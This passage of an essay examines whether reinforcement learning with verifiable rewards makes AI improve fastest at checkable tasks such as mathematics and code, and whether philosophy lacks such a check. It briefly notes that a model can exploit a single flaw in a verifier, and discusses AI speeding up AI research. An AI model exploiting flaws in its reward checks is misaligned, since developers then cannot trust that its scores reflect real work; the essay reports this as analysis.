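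A verifier that checks only final answers also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests, among other things, whether another model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and concludes that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that it can. This may not matter to someone who only needs a number, but a reader of philosophy mostly wants the reasoning.

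### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence is based on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

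Training can raise a model's success rate on first attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a first attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

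Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning for 25 school-level problems that it had rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar test on 29 problems that a model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

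The trained model's advantage can also come from just a few words. Zhang and colleagues had the original model write answers, but used the trained model's next word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on four years of AIME problems. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. Each substitution affects everything the model writes afterwards, so a few can change the whole solution.

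Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model had available. They taught a small model to solve problems in an artificial kind of arithmetic, where it could work forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Versions taught only one strategy levelled off at about 50% or 60% on harder problems. A version taught both, which at first chose between them at random, reached at least 95%, mainly because reinforcement learning taught it which strategy suited which problem. The researchers saw no new strategies emerge.

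Other experiments suggest that RLVR can do more than this. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to play chess, where they could check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out good moves the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced some bad ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, often found the same decline that Yue's team had found when models were given many attempts. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that their original model rarely solved, training increased the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

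*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests how to reconcile these results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained small models from scratch on artificial problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning didn't increase the number of these problems that a model could solve when given 128 attempts at each. When they used reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, the models also improved on problems with up to 20 operations, which the original model almost never solved. They conclude that RLVR extends a model's abilities when the training problems are difficult but not out of reach.

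This makes sense if a hard problem consists of easier steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. An almost impossible task has become feasible only because each step is more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR produces new abilities in roughly this way.

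The model may still need practice at putting the steps together. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that required both, and scores stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports better results from training on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary training.

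Most of the models in these experiments are small, so the results are only weak evidence about the much larger models that leading companies train for longer. But the dispute matters less for P1 than it might seem, because both sides agree that RLVR makes a model much more likely to succeed at the first attempt, which is what automation requires. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone with a verifier that can pick out the right attempt.

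If RLVR mostly strengthens existing abilities, a model may have philosophical ability that RLVR is unable to strengthen. A pretrained model might already write an excellent argument about Newcomb's problem once in a thousand attempts, but developers would lack a score that could make such arguments common.

### How the gains grow with computing power

P1 could be true and still matter little if reinforcement learning soon became too expensive to continue. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in late 2025 that this was about to happen.

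Ord compared using more computing power for reinforcement learning with using it to let the finished model think longer before answering. His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In both, accuracy on AIME problems rises in a roughly straight line as computing power increases 100-fold. With 100 times as much thinking, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%, while with 100 times as much training, it rises from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much training. OpenAI's later graph for o1 and o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

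He then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining, and earlier research suggests that about 1,000 times more thinking gives the same improvement. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, matching one of those steps would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first only because companies had been using so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the whole training run about 9% more expensive. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that the leading companies were close to this point, and that gains would stop being cheap after one or two more jumps in reasoning ability.

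Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's evidence is thin because he had to read the slopes from a few points on a company's graphs. Better methods can also make the line steeper. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) presents an improved training recipe. By Epoch AI's reading, its line is more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable benchmarks, though the recipe was tested with far less computing power than OpenAI used. Performance still eventually levels off with this recipe. The researchers used the early stages of a run to predict its result after 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip).

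Epoch AI also expects the cost of long thinking to fall quickly. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million.

In the comments on the online version of Ord's *How well does RL scale?*, one reader objected that the comparison leaves out the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which more thinking stops helping a model. Ord agreed that training lets models make good use of longer thinking, and said that most of its benefit comes from this. But he was concerned that users then have to pay for the longer thinking every time.

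Ord suggested that the slope is shallow because reinforcement learning provides so little information. A whole attempt earns one pass or fail, while pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every word. Another reader pointed out that a constant disadvantage would shift the line without making it less steep.

They agreed that longer attempts could explain part of the difference. In DeepSeek's run, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If attempts lengthen at a steady rate, the total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more computing power allows only ten times more steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope of the line. Ord wasn't sure of the assumptions behind this calculation. If it is right, developers could recover some of the loss by keeping attempts short.

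Ord's analysis doesn't contradict P1, because a skill without a verifier gets none of this training at any price. But if reinforcement learning becomes a poor use of money, companies may spend more on pretraining, which improves both philosophy and programming, so checkable skills may pull ahead by less. His forecast now looks too pessimistic about the pace of AI, since progress in mathematics and code didn't slow in the year after he made it, though that doesn't show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning.

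### Whether P1 holds

Supporting P1 requires evidence that a better check leads to faster learning when everything else is equal. Experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers can provide it because they keep the task and the model the same, whereas mathematics and philosophy differ in many other ways. In one such experiment, described by Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues trained a model to write programs. The model scored 20.8 with accurate tests. When they added enough random errors to reduce J to 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances, and it learned nothing when J was zero.

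Checks must be fast and cheap because current methods need many scored attempts. A method that learned as much from a few hundred attempts would make expert marking practical and weaken P1 considerably.

A verifier can make many random errors and still train a model well, while one that is almost always right can ruin a model if it has a single flaw that the model can exploit. Improving a verifier's overall accuracy can also make little difference. In another study in the survey, researchers replaced a standard mathematics checker with a far more accurate one, and the trained model improved by only 0.8 points. A philosophy verifier that occasionally disagreed with experts would therefore be less of a problem than one that consistently overrated confident prose.

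With current methods, P1 also requires that the model already succeed some of the time. A perfect verifier doesn't help with a problem the model never solves, unless developers can find easier problems that lead up to it.

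## Whether progress since 2024 has followed checkability

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and other developers soon adopted similar training. If P1 is true, the public record should show that AI has since improved faster at tasks with good automatic checks than at tasks without them.

The best way to test whether progress has followed checkability is to compare AI's performance on the same kind of task at two different dates. A single impressive result shows how good AI is at something, but not how quickly it improved. Many such comparisons exist for checkable tasks, but few for anything else.

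### Mathematics and software

In April 2025, one OpenAI model scored roughly 27% on the very hard problems of FrontierMath, which are checked against an answer key. By September 2026, models had reached 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Unsolved problems have no answer key. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Mathematicians have to check the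 others by reading the argument. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

Software did more of the checking for VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers by a formula like the determinant's but without the minus signs. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a proof checker, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement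 means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, but that is a much smaller job than checking the proof.

The same kind of checker works on software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. Experts once needed 20 person-years to prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct. Each of Claude's proofs covers every input within its stated limits, but only the property that somebody chose to state. One shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but not that the programs do anything useful.

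A check helps in two ways in cases like these. During training, it makes the model more likely to succeed. Afterwards, it lets people make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that pass. A 9% success rate is therefore much more valuable in mathematics, where a computer can sort many of the results, than in philosophy. P1 covers only the first benefit. Both support C1, but the second could produce a burst of new theorems even if the model's underlying ability had hardly improved.

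Measurements over time are better evidence for P1 itself. Cybersecurity tasks usually have a clear test of success, such as whether the model got into the system. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute gives a success rate of about 50% on one group of these tasks for models up to October 2025, compared with just over 10% in early 2024.

The timing of the recent speed-up also roughly fits the argument. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of these figures, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It links the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that spending makes up a sizable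 share of the total. METR's November 2026 report on the newest public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), showed little sign of a slowdown.

The longest tasks that AI completes tend to be unusually easy to specify. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR staff member, gives the examples of writing a web browser, writing a C compiler and porting a very large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The AI systems did these tasks imperfectly, but better than their measured time horizons suggested. An AI writing a compiler can test it by compiling existing programs and checking whether they run, so it can find its own mistakes throughout a long project.

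### Work that people grade

The cleanest comparison comes from METR's review of AI-written code, described earlier, in which software maintainers and automatic tests graded the same work. The maintainers were stricter than the tests, and the share of changes they would accept rose by almost 10 percentage points a year less than the share that passed the tests. This is what P1 predicts, since developers can train models on tests but can't easily train them on a maintainer's opinion. However, the study covered few models, and METR considered the difference in trends only suggestive.

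Results on professional work fit the argument much less well. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, won or tied about 12% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, did so about 48% of the time, and GPT-5.2, released that December, about 71%.

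That is a rise of about 59 points in 19 months, while FrontierMath scores rose by about 67 points in 17 months. The two scales aren't comparable, because a point on one may be much harder to gain than a point on the other. Still, performance on human-graded work improved substantially alongside mathematics.

A defender of P1 can point out that much of the work in GDPval is partly checkable, since an expert can see whether a spreadsheet adds up or a brief cites the right statute. The tasks also come with full instructions and all the necessary files, whereas real jobs include working out what the client needs. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the models got better at the parts that no program scores. As with maintainable code, progress on those parts counts against either P3 or P4.

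Prose is another case that fits the pattern poorly. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the results blind. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers finetuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, expert readers preferred the AI's passages, by a wide margin for fidelity to the author's style and a smaller one for quality.

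That training used no verifier, and the model improved by imitating existing books. The study shows that an uncheckable skill can improve sharply and cheaply when good examples are available. It doesn't show that AI can sustain a good novel, because a short passage in the style of a known novelist is about as favourable a test of imitation as one could design. It is also unclear whether philosophy's existing examples are good enough, since philosophers disagree about which ones reach true conclusions.

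Medical diagnosis probably isn't a third exception. Although the process is open-ended, published cases generally come with a diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed, so each has something like an answer key. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study compares AI with physicians at one time, so it can't show how fast diagnosis improved compared with mathematics.

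Open-ended research is closer to philosophy because a researcher has to choose the question as well as answer it. For *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a team built six AI agents from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code and gave them four machine learning research ideas. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth became a paper that passed both AI and human review at a conference that required the main author to be an AI. Four attempts with models from 2025 are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, and the team chose a field where agents could run every experiment on a computer.

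A comparison by one tester is more informative because the same person judged both kinds of work. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of the tester's results, reports that AI did what looks like three to twelve months of useful work on software projects whose results were easy to verify. On AI research, it made progress that would take an expert days to a week, on a target that was already well optimised, and mostly by adjusting existing methods. Its ideas were poor, it chose experiments badly, and it wasted time waiting for them to finish. The tester also found that AI often made up for bad judgement by doing a large amount of work. That strategy depends on being able to tell which of the work succeeded.

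### AI research at Anthropic and Google

AI companies are a natural place to look for a split between checkable and uncheckable work, because their researchers do both. A computer can test the code they write but not their decisions about which experiments are worth running.

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

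Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Its rough guess was that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

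Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress has been steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The scores of unreleased models make that argument harder to defend.

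News coverage tended to drop the words "well-specified". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it's uncertain how far it applies to more complex work. METR had no matching index for open-ended tasks, so its result shows that progress on checkable tasks sped up, as P1 would lead us to expect, but not whether progress on other tasks did too.

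Details from inside the company suggest that the help went into programming experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that ten quick experiments can still produce nothing worth keeping, and that a researcher with a clean result still has to decide what to try next.

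A simple calculation shows how a large gain in coding shrinks into a smaller one in research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) considered what this implies about a researcher's total output, using standard economic models and assuming that the new code was as good as the old. In one of them, the Cobb–Douglas model, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and other work hasn't sped up, the gain is

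8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is coding's share of the work. If coding took only a quarter of the time, the gain would be a factor of about 1.7. Even if progress in coding is enormous, people benefit less when a smaller share of their work is checkable.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more cautious. It found that AI was automating some components of Google's AI research, with humans still involved, but had not significantly accelerated that research from end to end. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

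That combination fits P1 well, since it is easier to check whether code passes its tests than whether someone made the right decision about what it should do. But a company may also keep people involved for security or responsibility reasons, even where the AI would have managed alone. The 88% would be stronger evidence if Google had measured how many changes would have gone wrong without the human.

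Google's position may also be shifting. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This needn't contradict the October report, since AI can help a great deal without measurably speeding up the whole process. An executive's remark is also weaker evidence than a company's internal measurements.

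### Money and attention

Perhaps mathematics and code improved fastest because companies tried hardest there. Karpathy moved some way towards this view in April 2026, in a talk at a conference run by the investment firm Sequoia. Karpathy, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, posted an account of the talk that an AI model had written for him. It includes a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

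"Training attention" means how much effort laboratories put into training a model on a task. His example is that GPT-4 was much better at chess than its predecessor. He suggests this may be because OpenAI included more chess data, rather than because the model was smarter in general.

The formula can't be exact. If literary prose had zero verifiability, no amount of attention could help, yet $81 of finetuning made a large difference. But Karpathy is right that a check improves a model only if someone trains the model against it. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes another example from the talk, in which a leading model could reorganise a 100,000-line program but recommended walking to a car wash 50 metres away. Anyone can check that answer, since the car has to be there too, so lack of attention explains the mistake better than lack of a check.

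The dates don't separate the two explanations, because money grew along with reinforcement learning. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the revenue growth of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Attention also depends partly on checkability, since a company that sees training work well on code has a good reason to spend more on code.

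Two kinds of case would separate the effect of checkability from that of companies' attention. One is a checkable task that the large companies have ignored. If checkability matters in its own right, a small team should be able to make fast progress on it with little money, and the academic experiments with puzzles and artificial arithmetic described earlier support this. The other is an uncheckable skill that companies badly want, such as giving sound long-term business advice. If it improves as fast as code once they spend comparable sums on it, attention was the real cause. The distinction matters for the whole argument because companies could choose to invest in philosophy, but that wouldn't guarantee them a verifier for it. According to Dubach's account of the talk, nothing fundamental prevents laboratories from training models to have good taste in code, and they just haven't done it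 yet.

### Training data and physical work

The internet contains an enormous amount of code and mathematics, so models may be good at both simply because they have read so much of it. Chess can help separate this explanation from checkability because AI has learned the game both from text and from checkable results. GPT-4 learned it largely from text. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero is far stronger, and it started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, which shows that a program with a good enough check can learn without human examples.

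Language models need data to get started, but data can't explain improvements made during reinforcement learning, such as DeepSeek's gains on AIME problems, which came without new worked examples. Fiction, political commentary and philosophy have a great deal of good text but no way to check the output. If models became as reliable in these fields as in programming, data would explain their progress better than checkability does.

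AI may instead have advanced fastest in work done on a computer, such as writing code and proofs, rather than in physical work such as a robot's. Robots are improving too. Google released a new model for controlling them in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable, with better dexterity and reliability. There is no common scale for comparing that progress with progress in mathematics.

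Philosophy helps test the two explanations because they lead to different predictions about it. Philosophers produce only text, so if progress depended on whether work is digital, AI should be automating philosophy about as fast as software, along with strategy memos and literary criticism. If progress depends on checkability, all three should lag behind code, and AI should do better on physical tasks with accurate simulations that take little compute than on physical tasks without them.

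### Which tasks get measured

AI may only appear to improve faster at checkable tasks because people measure them more. This objection is the hardest to dismiss, and it also weakens Wei's evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for understanding or forecasting how AI research is becoming automated. Most of what the public learns about this automation comes from what companies choose to release.

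The choice of benchmarks can also hide progress on checkable tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR employee, expresses doubt that the writer's colleagues could devise new software tasks hard enough to measure the best agents. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, their scores stop rising however much they improve, so human-graded work would seem to be catching up. Comparing GDPval with an older mathematics benchmark that models had already mastered may overstate the relative progress on human-graded work for this reason.

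To rule out selection, researchers would have to choose tasks before knowing how easy they are to score. They could take a random sample of what engineers, lawyers, managers and philosophers did last month, give every task to a model from 2024 and one from 2026, and have experts grade all the answers blind and in mixed order. If the newer model's advantage were about as large on the philosophers' tasks as on the engineers', general improvement would explain more of the last two years' record than checks would. METR's comparison of maintainers' judgments with test results is a small version of this study, and it supports P1. GDPval is much broader and supports P1 less strongly, but none of its tasks is as hard to judge as an original argument about Newcomb's problem.

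On present evidence, P1 explains the extreme results, where AI overtook experts at proofs and built large programs from clear specifications. It doesn't explain why AI also improved so much at ordinary professional work. Even someone who accepts P1 should therefore expect AI to keep improving at philosophy, and the argument for C1 needs a reason to think this improvement will be too slow or level off too soon.

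## Why philosophy has no checker, and whether that is special to it

According to P2, philosophy lacks a good verifier. This could be because of something peculiar to philosophy, or because philosophy is one of many disciplines whose results are hard to check. If philosophers use fairly ordinary methods, whatever makes AI good at history or biology should help with philosophy too, but if their methods are unlike anyone else's, AI might master every science and still be bad at philosophy.

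### Hands and landscapes

Dai compared philosophy with drawing hands at a time when image generators often gave people six fingers or two thumbs, though the same programs produced impressive landscapes. According to the explanations Dai collected from others, most hands in the training images are tiny and often partly hidden by other objects. Hands also make up a small share of the data, so little of the model's capacity goes to them.

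He thinks philosophy has the same obstacles. Good examples are scarce, a lot of unhelpful text is labelled "philosophy", and all of it together is a small part of what a model reads. But the remedies for badly drawn hands don't work for philosophy. Anyone can spot a sixth finger at a glance, people understand how hands are built well enough to put it into a program, and developers can take more photographs if they need more examples. Nobody can recognise bad philosophy that quickly, write down the principles behind good philosophy, or produce thousands of good new arguments on demand.

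One commenter pointed out that "scarce data" could mean that good philosophy exists but is hard to separate from the rest, in which case careful selection would help. It could also mean that people don't know what good philosophy is, so nobody could do the selecting. Dai thought either might be true.

Dai acknowledged in a comment that image generators later got much better at hands, but added that leading models of early 2025 still couldn't count fingers. Given a picture with eight fingers, three models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. The improvement in drawing hands shows that a conspicuous weakness in AI may not last long. But it is weak evidence that AI will get better at philosophy, because developers working on hands had all the remedies that Dai thinks philosophy lacks. The evidence would be stronger if hands had improved merely because models grew larger, since that would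 help with philosophy too.

Neglect probably played a part too. Another commenter, who helped publish a dataset of hands in 2020, was surprised that the makers of image generators were so unwilling to create their own.

John Wentworth suggested that the landscapes might be just as wrong as the hands, and that people notice errors in hands more. Dai answered that no human artist who could paint such landscapes would get the number of fingers wrong. But Wentworth's suggestion may fit philosophy better than the original comparison does. Nearly everyone misses a subtle mistake in an essay, as they would miss impossible shadows in a landscape, so the mistake usually goes uncorrected.

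### Formal ideals

Exceptionalism is the view that philosophy's methods differ in kind from those of the sciences. Dai's best evidence for it is that people have rough formal descriptions of ideal reasoning in mathematics and science, but not in philosophy.

In mathematics, the description consists of logic and set theory. Nearly all ordinary mathematics follows by fixed rules from a short list of axioms about sets. Each line of a fully written-out proof either is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of these rules, so a computer can check the proof without using the meaning of its symbols.

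For science, the description is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s. Write all your observations so far as a string of 0s and 1s, and consider every computer program whose output begins with that string. Give each program a weight:

weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

The probability that the next digit is 1 is the total weight of the programs that print a 1 next, divided by the total weight of all the programs that print a next digit. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight, which corresponds to scientists' preference for simple theories. A program stops counting as soon as an observation contradicts it.

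No computer can carry out the method in full, partly because of the halting problem: no general procedure can determine which programs will ever print the required digits. The method also leaves out much of what scientists do, such as designing experiments.

In a comment on Cleo Nardo's essay *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), Dai grants that both ideals are far from perfect, but says that philosophy has nothing remotely like them. He thinks this is because people understand the nature of mathematics and science much better than the nature of philosophy. That understanding helps them make progress in those fields and improve AI's abilities there.

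In a 2019 sketch of philosophical reasoning, Dai divided it into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing in response to past ideas, which affects how a person proposes and evaluates later ones. Developers might train a model to imitate the evaluating. But they have few examples of people proposing important new ideas, and the changes happen inside people's heads, where no training data can record them.

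Of the two formal ideals, only the one for mathematics is also a working verifier, as Lean shows. Nobody scores a model's physics with Solomonoff induction, and physicists tested theories successfully for centuries before it existed. Philosophy's lack of a formal ideal is good evidence that people understand philosophy poorly. But P2 is about whether they can check its results, and physics shows that people can check results without a formal theory of how they do it.

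### One more science

Timothy Williamson, who held Oxford's chair of logic for 23 years, is the best-known opponent of exceptionalism. In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture he gave in London in February 2026, he distinguishes two meanings of "science". The narrow one covers only natural science, with its experiments and measuring instruments, while the broad one covers any systematic and critical inquiry based on evidence. Mathematics and history are sciences only in the broad sense, but some questions, such as what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg, are for historians rather than physicists to answer.

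Williamson puts philosophy in this group. Philosophy's evidence includes logical proofs, common knowledge, findings from other sciences, and judgements about imaginary cases, which physicists also use. He called the belief that philosophy is special "a somewhat narcissistic delusion", including the belief that it is specially bad.

Williamson also thinks philosophers underestimate their progress because they have the wrong picture of science. In *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (2018), he points out that scientists who study complicated things rarely find laws without exceptions and instead build simplified models. A standard model of foxes and rabbits ignores hunters and allows for 199.5 rabbits, yet it explains why the two populations keep rising and falling out of step. He argues that philosophers have made progress of the same kind. For example, Rudolf Carnap developed a simple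 model of "possibly" and "necessarily" that linguists still build on.

Nardo argues from this view that if AI can automate the natural and formal sciences, it can automate philosophy too, since otherwise philosophy would be exceptional. Philosophers' methods overlap with scientists', so an AI that can use the scientists' methods should be able to use the philosophers'. And if philosophy advances through many small contributions rather than a few visionary leaps, thousands of copies of an AI could work on parts of it at once. Nardo wanted to share the argument but thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

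Even if Williamson is right, philosophy could lag behind engineering. Nardo's conclusion is about AI that has already automated the sciences, whereas C1 compares philosophy with engineering. On Williamson's view, the sciences differ from each other as much as philosophy differs from them. So AI could be superhuman at mathematics while still mediocre at history, and philosophy could lag along with history without being exceptional. P2 requires only that philosophy be among the disciplines whose results are hard to check.

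The point about thousands of copies is also weaker because software can't pick out good philosophy the way it can pick out valid proofs. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that professional philosophers have published more and more over the long term without converging on answers to the big questions. More AI work may not bring agreement either.

### What counts as feedback

Someone could reply to Nardo that physicists get feedback and moral philosophers don't, and that this difference matters regardless of whether philosophy is a science. An AI with a false theory of mechanics would soon design something that collapsed, but an AI could act on a false theory of ethics for a thousand years without making a wrong prediction.

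This is mostly right, but feedback doesn't have to come from things going wrong in the world. A false theorem about enormous infinite sets would never break a machine, but a sound proof checker would reject any proof of it. A false belief about Gettysburg does no damage either, but a letter in an archive can contradict it. The proof checker and the letter are both independent of the theory being tested, and people on both sides of a dispute will accept what they show.

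Philosophers can get feedback like this for some claims. Williamson compares a philosopher who gives advice on living happily, without evidence that it works, to a quack handing out pills. Researchers could test the advice by following the people who took it, but this would only show whether it made them happier, not whether happiness is the right aim. Medicine also serves a value, but doctors can test treatments because nearly everyone agrees that health is good, whereas in ethics people often disagree about the aim itself.

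People's moral opinions are easy to collect, but Williamson doesn't accept them as a test. A poll on capital punishment shows what people think of it, not whether it is permissible. Developers who train a model on human preferences about moral questions are using something very close to a poll.

Williamson's account of evidence doesn't help developers build a verifier. He holds that a person's evidence is everything they know, which would give philosophers plenty of it. But developers can't score an argument by this standard until they decide what people know, and the two sides of a philosophical dispute often disagree about that.

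Mathematicians also work mainly by thinking, so a lack of experiments can't be philosophy's only problem. A proof settles a mathematical question, perhaps after another round or two of finding and repairing mistakes, but Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical question. He compares philosophy to a computer that prints an answer but may later change it. The computer has solved the problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is right, but someone watching can never be sure that the current answer is the last. This is worse for training than a slow check, which eventually gives a score, because there is never a time when a developer could safely record one.

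### Questions that leave philosophy

Physics began as natural philosophy, and economics grew out of moral philosophy. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning entry in Cotton-Barratt's competition, Ruthenis describes how this happens. People work on nagging questions about some part of the world until they find concepts that let them study that part separately. The questions then stop counting as philosophy. If so, philosophy is hard almost by definition, because a question stays in it only as long as nobody has a good method for answering it.

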